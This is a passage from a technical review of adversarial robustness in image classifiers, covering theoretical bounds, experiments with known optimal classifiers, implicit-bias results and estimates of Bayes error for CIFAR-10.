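The perfect rule measures the length of the input and switches its answer at 1.15. It makes no errors, so the theorem sets no limit for it, and it withstands every change smaller than 0.15, half the gap between the spheres. A slightly larger change can fool it by moving an input off its sphere and past the middle of the gap. That doesn't make it less robust than the network with errors at 0.18, because the 0.18 covers only changes that keep the input on its sphere, and no such change can fool the perfect rule.

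Perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee a robust rule here, though, because there are no data in the gap. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z is a rotated copy of the input. This network is perfect exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. Setting them all to about 0.76 gives the midpoint rule. Setting them all just below 1 wraps the boundary tightly around the inner sphere, and the rule is then just as accurate but has almost no robustness on that sphere.

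This network became perfect when trained on 50 million points. When it was trained on one million, 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range, although its estimated error rate was only 10⁻²⁰. Even a network that started out perfect acquired errors within 1,000 training steps, while its average loss continued to fall. The theorem explains why a rule with a tiny error rate can still have errors near almost every input, but it applies only to imperfect rules.

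Gilmer and colleagues conclude that robustness on this dataset requires higher accuracy, not that it is impossible. For handwritten digits, they found that even this conclusion was premature. An error set containing 1% of the digits can be 6.59 away from a digit on average, while an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

### Bounds that also cover rules without errors

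The main theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues does not apply to perfect rules, for the same reason. It uses the error-region definition of an attack, under which no perturbation can fool a perfect rule.

When classes overlap, one can apply the argument within a class instead, as in the section on equal spread. For a round Gaussian class, the median distance to an error is at most 2.3σ if the optimal rule misclassifies 1% of the class, and at most 5.2σ if it misclassifies 1 in 10 million. A nonzero Bayes error therefore limits the optimal rule's robustness, but the limit loosens as the classes become easier to tell apart.

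In an appendix, Mahloujifar and colleagues drop the assumption that the classifier makes errors and instead count any change in its prediction as a successful attack. If a classifier assigns no single label to more than 99% of the data, its labels can be divided into two groups that each cover a sizable share. Expanding either group by a short distance makes it cover nearly all the data, so nearly every input is close to a point in the other group, which has a different label. This holds for any such classifier, including a Bayes-optimal one.

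For example, let inputs have 10,000 independent standard normal coordinates, and let the label be the sign of the first one. The Bayes-optimal rule never errs, but 95% of inputs lie within distance 2 of its boundary, while a typical input has length about 100. As in the striped example, a perturbation that crosses the boundary also changes the true label, so the rule's new answer is correct. This counts as vulnerability only under definitions that ignore the change in label.

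This version assumes that the data as a whole are concentrated, not just each class. For example, two equally common round Gaussian classes with means very far apart are each strongly concentrated, but enlarging one by much less than the distance between the means reaches almost none of the other. Hence α(b) stays near ½ at these distances and the argument doesn't apply, which is consistent with the theorem for equal Gaussians. Assuming that the whole dataset is concentrated largely amounts to assuming that no wide gap separates its classes.

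Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make a similar assumption in a less visible form. They suppose that a single function g produces all images from d independent standard normal numbers, the latent vector. The function is smooth: changing the latent vector by t changes the image by at most Lt. If a classifier gives no label to more than half of the images, perturbations of length η can change its answer on a share of at least

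1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²).

The proof applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to latent vectors and uses smoothness to convert distances between them into distances between images. At η = 2L the share is 83%. If L = 1 and images have the same typical length as latent vectors, about √d, a perturbation of this size is 2% of an image's length for d = 10,000. The bound gets stronger with more classes. At η = L/2, it guarantees 38% for two equally common classes, 63% for ten and 83% for a thousand.

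This theorem does not use the true labels, so it also covers Bayes-optimal rules, and Gilmer and colleagues point out that even perfect classifiers are subject to it. It relies on a single smooth generator for all the images. Suppose a gap of width G separates the images of two equally common classes. Along any path between latent vectors of the two classes, the generator must produce some images in the gap. By the same isoperimetric inequality, keeping these below 1% of all images requires L to be at least about 40G. The perturbation for which the theorem guarantees 83% is then at least about 80 times as wide as the gap, too large to show that a rule with its boundary in the middle of the gap is vulnerable to small perturbations.

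Fawzi and colleagues recognise this, noting that using a separate generator for each class amounts to a non-smooth generator. They also argue that if human vision withstands small perturbations, then no very smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent vector can describe natural images. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends bounds of this type to a broader set of distributions, for perturbations comparable to the natural noise in the data.

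Fawzi and colleagues estimated the bound by training generators with 100 latent dimensions on images of house numbers and on CIFAR-10. Whatever the classifier, a quarter of the generated house numbers have a perturbation of at most 36% of the image's length that changes its answer. For the CIFAR-10 generator, the figure is 10%. The networks they tested were far more fragile, with corresponding figures of at most 1.4% and 0.2%, even with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 bound doesn't rule out a classifier that is robust to the usual perturbations of up to 8/255 per coordinate. If an image has a root-mean-square coordinate of 0.5, 10% of its length is an ℓ2 change of about 2.8, while shifting every coordinate by 8/255 gives a change of 1.74.

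### Spread-out classes

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) replaces the generator with a limit on each class's probability density. Inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, as images do when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Let U be the highest density a class reaches. A uniform distribution over the cube would have U = 1.

Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. With two or more classes, this is true of every class except perhaps one. The rest of the cube has a volume of at least ½, and enlarging it by an ℓ2 distance ε leaves a safe region with a volume of at most exp(−2πε²)/(2πε). Since the density never exceeds U, the safe region contains at most U times that share of the class. For the remaining inputs, a share of at least

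1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

the classifier either errs already or gives a wrong answer somewhere within ε.

This argument doesn't require the classifier to make any ordinary errors, so it applies to every Bayes-optimal rule. Suppose one class is spread evenly over the left half of the cube and another over the right half. Then U is 2, and the perfect rule splits the cube in the middle. The theorem guarantees that at least 87% of each class is vulnerable at a budget of 0.5, though in this case every input is. That budget is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 55 in 3,072 dimensions.

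The result depends heavily on U, which can be extremely large even for classes that look spread out. Shafahi and colleagues use the example of perturbations of size 10, for which the term after the minus sign is about U · 10⁻²⁷⁵. In 3,072 dimensions, a class that evenly fills a smaller cube with sides of 0.81 has a U of about 10²⁸¹, so the bound guarantees nothing. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, sides of 0.995 are short enough to make the bound fail in the same way.

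Classes of real images probably vary much less than that. If they lie on low-dimensional surfaces, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little noise to each pixel thickens the surface enough to apply the theorem. The theorem then applies, but U can still be so large that the bound is of little use. Suppose a class lies on a flat ten-dimensional patch in 3,072 dimensions, and uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 thickens it in every other direction. Its U is still at least 10³⁰⁶², and the bound guarantees nothing for budgets below about 33.

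*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects to arguments of this type on similar grounds. Natural examples may all sit near the centre of a high-dimensional blob, even though most of its volume is close to its edge. A vacuous bound doesn't show that a class is safe, since two classes can occupy tiny regions and still touch.

The theorem is weakest for the ℓ∞ attacks that most experiments use. On the cube, the ℓ∞ bound has the same formula as the ℓ2 bound, and at a budget of 8/255 it guarantees nothing even for a uniform class. Shafahi and colleagues show that the ℓ∞ bound is nearly tight for some sets in the cube.

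### Dimension or distribution

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether high dimension itself causes vulnerability, by enlarging images of handwritten digits. They replaced each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by b². They prove that every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations of size ε on a given share of a class if and only if every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations of size bε on the same share.

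One direction of the theorem follows from averaging each block of a large image and classifying the result with a robust classifier for the small images. A perturbation of length r in the large image changes the averages by a vector of length at most r/b, so the new classifier withstands perturbations b times as large. As vectors, the images are also b times as long, so the relative size of the required perturbation stays the same. Conventionally trained networks still became much more fragile as the images grew, which must have been a failure of training. For adversarially trained networks, the curves of vulnerability against perturbation budget widened in proportion to b, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers.

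Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to CIFAR-10's more complex images, which spread each class more widely and so lower U, and they conclude that the data distribution is the main cause of vulnerability. The comparison is consistent with that view but can't prove it, because it measures the vulnerability of trained networks instead of the fundamental limits.

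Richardson and Weiss's work on optimal classifiers leads to the same view. They derive conditions under which the optimal classifier is robust in any number of dimensions, so high dimension is not sufficient for vulnerability. It isn't necessary either, because a single direction in which one class hardly varies can make the optimal rule fragile, as in the one-dimensional example with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1.

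### Small-volume classes and robust classifiers

Pal and colleagues instead ask what the data must look like if a robust classifier exists. They call a distribution "concentrated" if most of its mass lies in a region of tiny volume. This differs from concentration of measure, which is strong for a uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere, so "small-volume" is a clearer name.

Their Theorem 2.1 assumes that inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, far enough from its surface that no permitted perturbation leaves the ball. Suppose some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at an ℓ2 budget of ε. Then at least one class has all but a share δ of its mass in a region with a volume of at most

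C · e^(−nε),

where C is the volume of the region in which the classifier predicts that class. For the proof, note that inputs the attacker can't push out of the predicted region must lie at least ε inside it. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, removing a layer of thickness ε from any region within the unit ball leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is about 10⁻¹⁴¹.

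This condition is less demanding than it sounds. A ball of radius 0.9 also has 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the volume of the unit ball, and the theorem's assumption already places all the data inside that smaller ball. The theorem improves on this only by measuring volume relative to the predicted region instead of the whole ball. If K classes are equally common, every class must satisfy a similar condition, but C is then the volume of the largest predicted region. That region fills at least 1/K of the ball, so the improvement is at most a factor of K. Robustness therefore requires a small volume, but many distributions with no robust classifier also have one.

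Pal and colleagues acknowledge that a small volume is not sufficient, since all the classes might occupy the same tiny region. Theorem 3.1 therefore also requires the classes to stay apart, and it gives the bound of δ + γ from the section on equal spread. The classifier in the proof predicts a class everywhere within ε of that class's region, except where another class's region is also within ε.

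The proof uses only the separation between regions, not their volume. But in high dimensions, regions can be far apart only if at least one of them is small. On the unit sphere in 500 dimensions, two regions of equal area that are 0.3 apart can each cover at most about 0.04% of the surface.

Pal and colleagues use two equally common classes on a unit sphere to illustrate why the earlier bounds do not rule out robust classifiers for such data. In class 1, distance from a point P, measured along the surface, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniform over the rest of the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues' bound for spheres subtracts a term proportional to the peak density of class 1. That density is infinite at P, because the area at a given distance from P shrinks to zero as the distance does, so the bound guarantees nothing.

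The rule with its boundary at 0.1 from P makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, an attacker can fool it on 10% of class 1, which gives a robust error of 5%. Class 2 adds almost nothing to this error because very little of a high-dimensional sphere is near P. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can fool the rule on all of class 1 and the robust error is 50%, although Pal and colleagues call the rule robust.

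That rule is the only Bayes-optimal one, apart from differences of probability zero, because class 2 occurs everywhere outside the small cap around P. But Theorem 3.1 allows a classifier to fail on a share δ of the data, so the robust classifier it guarantees need not be Bayes-optimal. Here the robust classifier can misclassify the few class-2 points near P. In 100 dimensions, moving the boundary from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the ordinary error from zero to less than 10⁻³³. The new rule's robust error stays below 10⁻¹⁵ at every budget up to 0.3, while the Bayes-optimal rule fails on half of all inputs at a budget of 0.3.

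## Experiments in which the optimal classifier is known

A trained network can be fragile because the optimal classifier is itself fragile, or because training failed to find a robust one. To separate these causes, Richardson and Weiss made image datasets from distributions with known densities.

### Fifteen datasets of faces and digits

They started from MNIST and from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "Smiling". For each task, they split the images into two classes and fitted a separate mixture of factor analysers to each. The face models have ten factors per component and one component per thousand images, and the digit models have six factors per component and 25 components per class. They then sampled new training and test images from the fitted models. This produced twelve face tasks and three digit tasks (0 or 6, 2 or 7, 4 or 5).

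Each task has two versions. In the symmetric version, every component has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every coordinate, which approximates the conditions under which the optimal classifier is provably robust. The asymmetric version adds one round component to each class, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a centre near the average image of the dataset. The centres of the two added components differ slightly, along a direction in which the images vary little. The asymmetric version approximates the conditions under which the optimal classifier is provably vulnerable.

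To measure robustness, Richardson and Weiss let an attack program change each test image as much as it needed to, then averaged the ℓ2 length of the change over all successful attacks on correctly classified images. When the average was below 1.5, people could hardly tell the altered faces from the originals, and the vast majority of pixel values had moved by at most 5/255. At around 3, the faces looked clearly different. The optimal classifiers were close to 100% accurate on every dataset, but the changes that fooled them differed greatly between the versions.

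| Task | Asymmetric version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Smiling or not | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

An attack gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that fools the classifier, but for the symmetric version, theory also gives a lower limit. A male or female face is on average 6.2 from the nearest subspace of the other class, and with little noise the optimal classifier withstands changes of up to half that distance, or 3.1. The measured 3.3 is therefore close to the true value, and a better attack could hardly lower it.

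The asymmetric results are less informative about real faces because images from the added components are average faces under heavy noise, which would not appear in a photo collection. The results confirm that an optimal classifier for face-like images can be fragile, but the distribution was deliberately constructed to make it so.

### Trained classifiers on the symmetric data

Richardson and Weiss then trained three types of classifier on the symmetric datasets, where a robust and accurate rule certainly exists. The first was a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time. The second was a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with the flat boundary that has the widest margin. The third was a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which compares an input with stored training images and gives much more weight to nearby ones. The table gives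 the average ℓ2 change that fooled each classifier.

| Task | Optimal | Convolutional network | Linear machine | Radial-kernel machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| 0 or 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| 4 or 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

On these twelve face tasks, the network was at least 98% accurate but withstood only about a quarter as much change as the optimal classifier. The gap was much smaller for digits, where the network withstood 62% and 70% as much change as the optimal classifier. Richardson and Weiss call the network vulnerable in all 15 cases, which is a strong word for the digit results. A network was also fragile on the noisy copies of two faces from the section on equal spread.

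Robustness hardly changed as the number of training images rose to a million, as the first layer grew from 4 to 32 filters, or as the network got deeper, up to about 20 layers. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

Richardson and Weiss tried adversarial training with TRADES, the method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues proposed together with their decomposition of robust error. It penalises a network for changing its prediction near a training image, and a parameter sets the weight of the penalty. Only one setting gave a robust network, and that network was considerably less accurate than the optimal classifier. Robustness doesn't require this loss of accuracy on these data, because the optimal classifier is both robust and accurate.

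Richardson and Weiss also describe the radial-kernel machine as both accurate and robust. That description is fair for the digits, where the machine made no errors on unperturbed images. But on the twelve face tasks its accuracy averaged 95%, and fell to 86% for brown hair, while the network averaged almost 100%.

### Real faces and CIFAR-10

The ranking was the same on real images. Richardson and Weiss trained the three classifiers on photographs for five CelebA attributes and on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cat and deer. Small changes fooled the network and the linear machine, while fooling the radial-kernel machine took larger ones. The radial-kernel machine was also less accurate than the network, by 2.6 percentage points on average for the faces and by 7% for CIFAR-10. The linear machine was the most fragile of the three, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was another 25% lower,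 so low accuracy alone does not make a classifier robust.

The optimal classifier for these photographs is unknown, so the runs can't show how much robustness the network missed. Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that the radial-kernel machine might have given up some accuracy for robustness.

### How far to trust the measurements

The finding about convolutional networks is the most secure. Theory guarantees most of the optimal classifier's robustness, and the attacks on the networks produced actual images that fooled them, so a stronger attack could only have shown the networks to be less robust. Richardson and Weiss used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the network, with 500 steps and three rounds of tuning.

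The case for the radial-kernel machine is weaker, because a stronger attack could overturn the result. On the synthetic "Eyeglasses" task, the machine classified every unperturbed image correctly and still classified 22% of them correctly after the attack. The attack must have failed on those images, because it had no size limit and a large enough perturbation can change any answer. On real photographs for the same attribute, the attack failed on at least 28% of images. The averages exclude these failures, which makes no difference for the networks because practically every attack on them succeeded.

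Such failures are a warning sign of gradient masking, in which a classifier's score is so flat around an input that the gradient gives an attack no useful direction, even if an error is close by. A radial kernel is prone to this because the influence of each stored image falls exponentially with squared distance, and Richardson and Weiss chose the narrowest kernel that still gave high accuracy. They attacked these machines mainly with a simpler program that takes fixed steps along the gradient. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave similar results where they tried it, but it also follows the gradient. The figure of 2.23 for "Smiling" is therefore an upper limit, and the true value could be much lower.

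The synthetic images only partly resemble real ones. They are somewhat blurred, so they lack the fine detail that may contain many of the fragile features of photographs. Networks trained on the symmetric faces still worked on real photographs, with an accuracy about five percentage points lower than that of networks trained on real ones. But the synthetic tasks are much easier. A network classifies "Smiling" correctly every time on synthetic faces and about 89% of the time on photographs, which suggests that the classes are further apart in the fitted models than in real faces.

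The networks were small even for their time, and Richardson and Weiss did not test pretrained or much larger ones. Their experiments show that ordinary training can miss a robust optimum on image-like data, but not that it would do so for every network.

### Why training can end at a fragile rule

When many settings of a network's weights fit the training data, the training method tends to find some rather than others. This tendency is called implicit bias, and several theorems show that it can lead to fragile networks. The theorems all concern clustered data, and a small example is enough to show the problem.

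Suppose the data form K tight clusters, half of them in each class. The cluster centres have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so any two are √2 apart. The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the class of the nearest centre and withstands changes up to almost √2/2, or 0.71. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that no classifier can do better. If changes of size √2/2 are allowed, any classifier's robust error is at least the smaller class's share of the clusters, which is one half here.

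An averaging rule adds up the input's similarity (inner product) to all the centres of each class and picks the class with the larger sum. It is just as accurate, but an attacker can lower the similarity to every centre of the correct class by 1/K and raise the similarity to every centre of the other class by 1/K. Together, these K changes have an ℓ2 length of only 1/√K, and they produce a tie.

| Clusters (K) | Nearest-centre rule withstands | Averaging rule withstands |
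|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

With 20 clusters, the attacked input still has a similarity of 0.95 to its own centre and 0.05 to each centre of the other class, so its true class is as clear as before. The attack works only because of how the rule adds up the evidence, whereas in the example with 10,000 weak features the attacker had to cancel real evidence.

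In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved that training leads to this kind of fragility. Their networks have one layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The network's score is a weighted sum of these outputs. The data come from K round Gaussian clusters with equal spread and nearly perpendicular centres. A robust and accurate network exists, with one unit per cluster. But once gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) has made the training loss small enough, it converges to a network that misclassifies almost every input after a change of order 1/√K. The same perturbation, with its sign depending on the class, fools every network that training might reach on nearly all inputs.

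An earlier theorem by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, covered only attacks on the training points, mainly in datasets with fewer points than dimensions. In their experiments, the same perturbation also worked on much larger datasets.

Both proofs start from a known result: for these networks, gradient flow converges to a stationary point of the problem of fitting all the training data with a fixed margin and the smallest possible weights. That sounds as if it should favour robustness, and for a linear rule it does favour the most robust linear boundary. In a network, however, small weights and distant boundaries are different things. In the cluster example, a network with one unit per cluster needs a total of K, counting half the sum of the squared weights. One averaging unit per class needs only √(2K). For 20 clusters, that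 is 20 against 6.3, so the fragile network is the cheaper one by far. (The theorems are stronger than this comparison, since they cover every stationary point and not just the cheapest.)

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analysed gradient descent over a finite number of steps and proved that each unit's weights approach the average of its class's cluster centres. They assume that the number of dimensions is at least of order K¹⁰, where K is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion dimensions, ignoring constants. Their simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions showed the same averaging, so the assumption is probably much stronger than necessary.

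The theory correctly predicts which classifier is more robust in Richardson and Weiss's experiments, but not by how much. For perpendicular clusters, the optimal rule withstands a change √(K/2) times as large as the averaging rule does, and the averaging rule is also what a linear support vector machine would learn. The next table compares this factor with the measured ones, treating each component of the fitted models as a cluster.

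| Tasks | Components | Predicted factor | Optimal vs linear machine | Optimal vs network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 50 | 5 | 2.7 to 3.1 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Faces | About 200 | About 10 | 5.4 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 4.0 |

The gap does widen with the number of components. But these components are neither round nor perpendicular, and the networks are deep and convolutional, so averaging is at best part of the explanation.

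The low dimension of the data may be another part of the explanation. Each update to a first-layer unit's weights is a linear combination of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the component of the weights perpendicular to it never changes from its random starting value. The network's score can then vary steeply in directions in which the data do not vary at all. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that this leaves large gradients perpendicular to the subspace, and that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduces them. The proof covers a single flat subspace, whereas the symmetric faces lie near many flat patches, with a little noise.

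### Training that does find the robust rule

If averaging is the problem, more detailed labels should help, and Li and colleagues prove that they do. A network trained by gradient descent to predict the cluster, instead of only the class, develops separate units for separate clusters and is as robust as possible up to a constant factor. This result depends on gradient descent as well as the labels, because Li and colleagues also construct a network that predicts every cluster correctly but is still fragile, and gradient descent doesn't reach it. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained with ten labels withstood attacks on a two-class task better than networks trained with only two labels.

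A different activation function can have the same effect without extra labels. Min and Vidal's *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) attributes the averaging to how units align with the data early in training. An ordinary ReLU unit is pulled equally toward every cluster of its class that activates it, so it aligns with their average. Their polynomial version multiplies a unit's output by a power of the cosine of the angle between input and weights. With an exponent of p = 3, a cluster with twice the cosine pulls four times as hard, so the unit aligns with the nearest cluster alone.

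Min and Vidal's 2025 paper proves that for p above 2, gradient flow on such a network comes close to the greatest possible robustness without any adversarial examples in training. In a simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, the polynomial network with p = 3 came close to this optimum. An ordinary ReLU network, a deeper one, a network with a different standard activation and a linear classifier were all less robust. The proof requires very tight clusters, and every unit must start clearly closer to one cluster than to the others. Random starting weights do not meet this second condition in high dimensions, but Min and Vidal found that training from them still worked.

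One can also avoid the problem by computing the optimal rule instead of relying on training to find it. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) builds a classifier that is the Bayes rule for a Gaussian mixture, using the internal features of a pretrained network as inputs. Such a rule's robustness to pixel changes also depends on how far a small change can move an image's features.

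### Whether robustness needs a very large network

Some theory suggests that networks are fragile because they are too small. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) measure robustness by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under their assumptions, if a classifier with p parameters fits n noisy training examples in d dimensions too well, this distance is at most on the order of √(p/(nd)). A robust classifier that fits the data this closely therefore needs about nd parameters, far more than the number of examples.

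"Too well" means a training error clearly below the lowest true error that any classifier of the given type can reach, so that lowest error must be above zero. On the symmetric datasets it is practically zero, so the bound doesn't apply. The robust network of Frei and colleagues confirms that robustness on such data doesn't require a very large network. For ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, it has about 31,000 parameters regardless of the number of training examples, while nd (the number of examples times the number of dimensions) is about three billion for a million examples.

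Making a network wider is also not enough to make it robust, since the theorem of Frei and colleagues holds for networks of any width. This agrees with what Richardson and Weiss saw when they widened their networks. On real MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, however, von Berg and colleagues found that the average distance to the boundary grew with width. Width may matter more on these images because real labels are noisier, or because von Berg and colleagues tested a different range of sizes.

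## Whether the optimal classifier for real images is robust

For real photographs, unlike the synthetic faces, nobody can compute the optimal classifier and attack it, so the evidence about its robustness is indirect. It comes from distances between images, estimates of how much the classes overlap, the best trained networks, human judgements, and classifiers that approximate the class densities.

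### Distances between images of different classes

Yang and colleagues searched four datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels, measured in ℓ∞ distance. A classifier can label both images in a pair correctly under every attack within the perturbation budget only if the images are more than twice that budget apart. The last column of the table divides half the smallest distance by the budget, so a robust classifier can exist for those images if the value is above 1.

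| Dataset | Budget | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Half the smallest distance ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of ImageNet's classes, still has a ratio of 5.7 at the more common ImageNet budget of 4/255. The SVHN figures leave out three images, including a duplicated picture with conflicting labels, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions.

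Apart from these exceptions, some classifier labels every training image correctly under any attack within these budgets, and the test images look no harder to classify. The optimal-transport bounds on image datasets are mostly consistent with this. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods. The three most robust methods they tried did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of them and improved test accuracy with and without an attack.

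These measurements are much weaker evidence about the distribution the images came from. In ℓ∞, two images are far apart if even one coordinate differs a lot. If two 32-by-32 photographs of the same motionless scene have independent noise of standard deviation 0.04 in every coordinate, the largest difference across their 3,072 coordinates will typically be about 0.21. Noise alone can therefore put two images of the same scene as far apart as the closest pair of CIFAR-10 images from different classes.

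We can conclude that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the whole distribution only if we assume that the samples represent the supports of the classes well. This is a large assumption with 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions.

### Estimating how far the classes overlap

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier provably labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. They calculate that no classifier can exceed 67.49% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The best certified result they cite is 62.84%.

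Zhang and Sun start from the idea that robustness forces each input to share its label with the whole ball around it. Across the distribution, this blurs each class density, as if every input had moved to a random point in its ball. Blurring cannot reduce the overlap between classes, so the Bayes error rises or stays the same. On two interlocking half-moons with a budget of 0.15, it rises from 8.54% to 9.24%. To get the cap, they subtract from 100% the share of blurred data within the budget of the blurred classes' decision boundary, and the share that is farther away but still misclassified.

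Zhang and Sun's published formula is not a valid lower limit on robust error in general, because it counts the perturbation twice. It blurs the densities, which models random perturbations, and then uses them to measure the strip around the boundary, which is already meant to cover the worst perturbation an attacker could choose. For the two normal distributions from the first section, with means 4 apart, standard deviation 1 and a budget of 1, the formula gives a lowest possible robust error of 19.5%, but the threshold halfway between the means has a robust error of 15.9%. With the original densities in place of the blurred ones, the formula gives exactly 15.9%.

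Another weakness of the CIFAR-10 figure is that it depends heavily on how Zhang and Sun smooth the class densities. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every image and adds up the bumps. With 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, narrow bumps hardly overlap, while wide ones make the classes overlap even where no ambiguous image has ever occurred.

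Networks also appear to have exceeded the cap. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a standard set of attacks, lists one that withstands them on 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. Its robust accuracy at 2/255 must be at least as high. The attacks might have missed some errors, so this comparison alone doesn't disprove the cap, but together with the Gaussian example it makes the cap hard to believe.

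Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are between 3.1% and 5.2%. But *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a review of how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust, lists a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 99.5% of test images correctly. With a Bayes error of 3.1%, even the optimal classifier would make about 310 mistakes on average on 10,000 test images, and this network makes about 50. The Bayes error for the dataset's own labels is therefore probably much lower than the estimate. Zhang and Sun point out that people gave mixed answers for over a third of CIFAR-10 images in a relabelling project, but this is partly because objects are hard to recognise in such tiny pictures.

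The two papers seem to conflict because they make different assumptions about the space between the sampled images. Yang and colleagues give each image one certain label and measure distances only between sampled images. Zhang and Sun also estimate the density between those images, and they allow labels to be uncertain. In response to the separation result, they argue that some uncertainty is inevitable because taking and compressing a photograph destroys information.

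That is reasonable, but label uncertainty doesn't by itself make an optimal classifier fragile. In the example of two squares with 30% label noise, the Bayes error and the robust error at any budget below 1 are both 30%. Zhang and Sun's stricter version of their limit, which counts an input as an error whenever its label is at all uncertain, would put the lowest possible error for those squares at 100%. The optimal classifier's fragility depends on how many photographs lie close to the decision boundary, which neither paper can measure.

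### Whether image datasets are concentrated

Another approach tests the argument that even a small set of errors lies close to nearly every input in high dimensions. This argument requires concentration of measure, which Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate from images in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. Their algorithm searches for a set that contains a given share of the images but grows as little as possible when expanded by the perturbation budget. It searches only simple sets, such as everything outside a few boxes, because a very complicated set could overfit the sample.

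For CIFAR-10 they found a set containing about 5% of the images that grows to only about 18% when every image within 8/255 of it is added. A classifier that made errors on exactly this set would fail on only about 18% of images under attack. The oldest adversarially trained network on RobustBench, from 2018, fails on 56% of test images under attack. Prescott, Zhang and Evans later searched among half-spaces and found sets that grow even less (*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, 2021).

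A rough calculation shows why half-spaces work well here. Salvatore and colleagues measured how many directions account for most of the variation in a set of images, using the participation ratio

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. For natural CIFAR-10 images of one class, it is about 10. The largest variance must then be at least a tenth of the total. If a typical coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.25, the total variance is 192, and the images have a standard deviation of at least 4.4 along the widest direction.

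An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74 in ℓ2. If images are roughly normally distributed along the direction in which they vary most, then the outermost 5% at one end grows to at most 10.6% of the images when we add every image the attacker could move into it. On a sphere with 3,072 dimensions, by contrast, a set with 5% of the area grows to cover nearly the whole sphere when expanded by a small distance. Images are not concentrated in this sense because they vary so much along a few directions.

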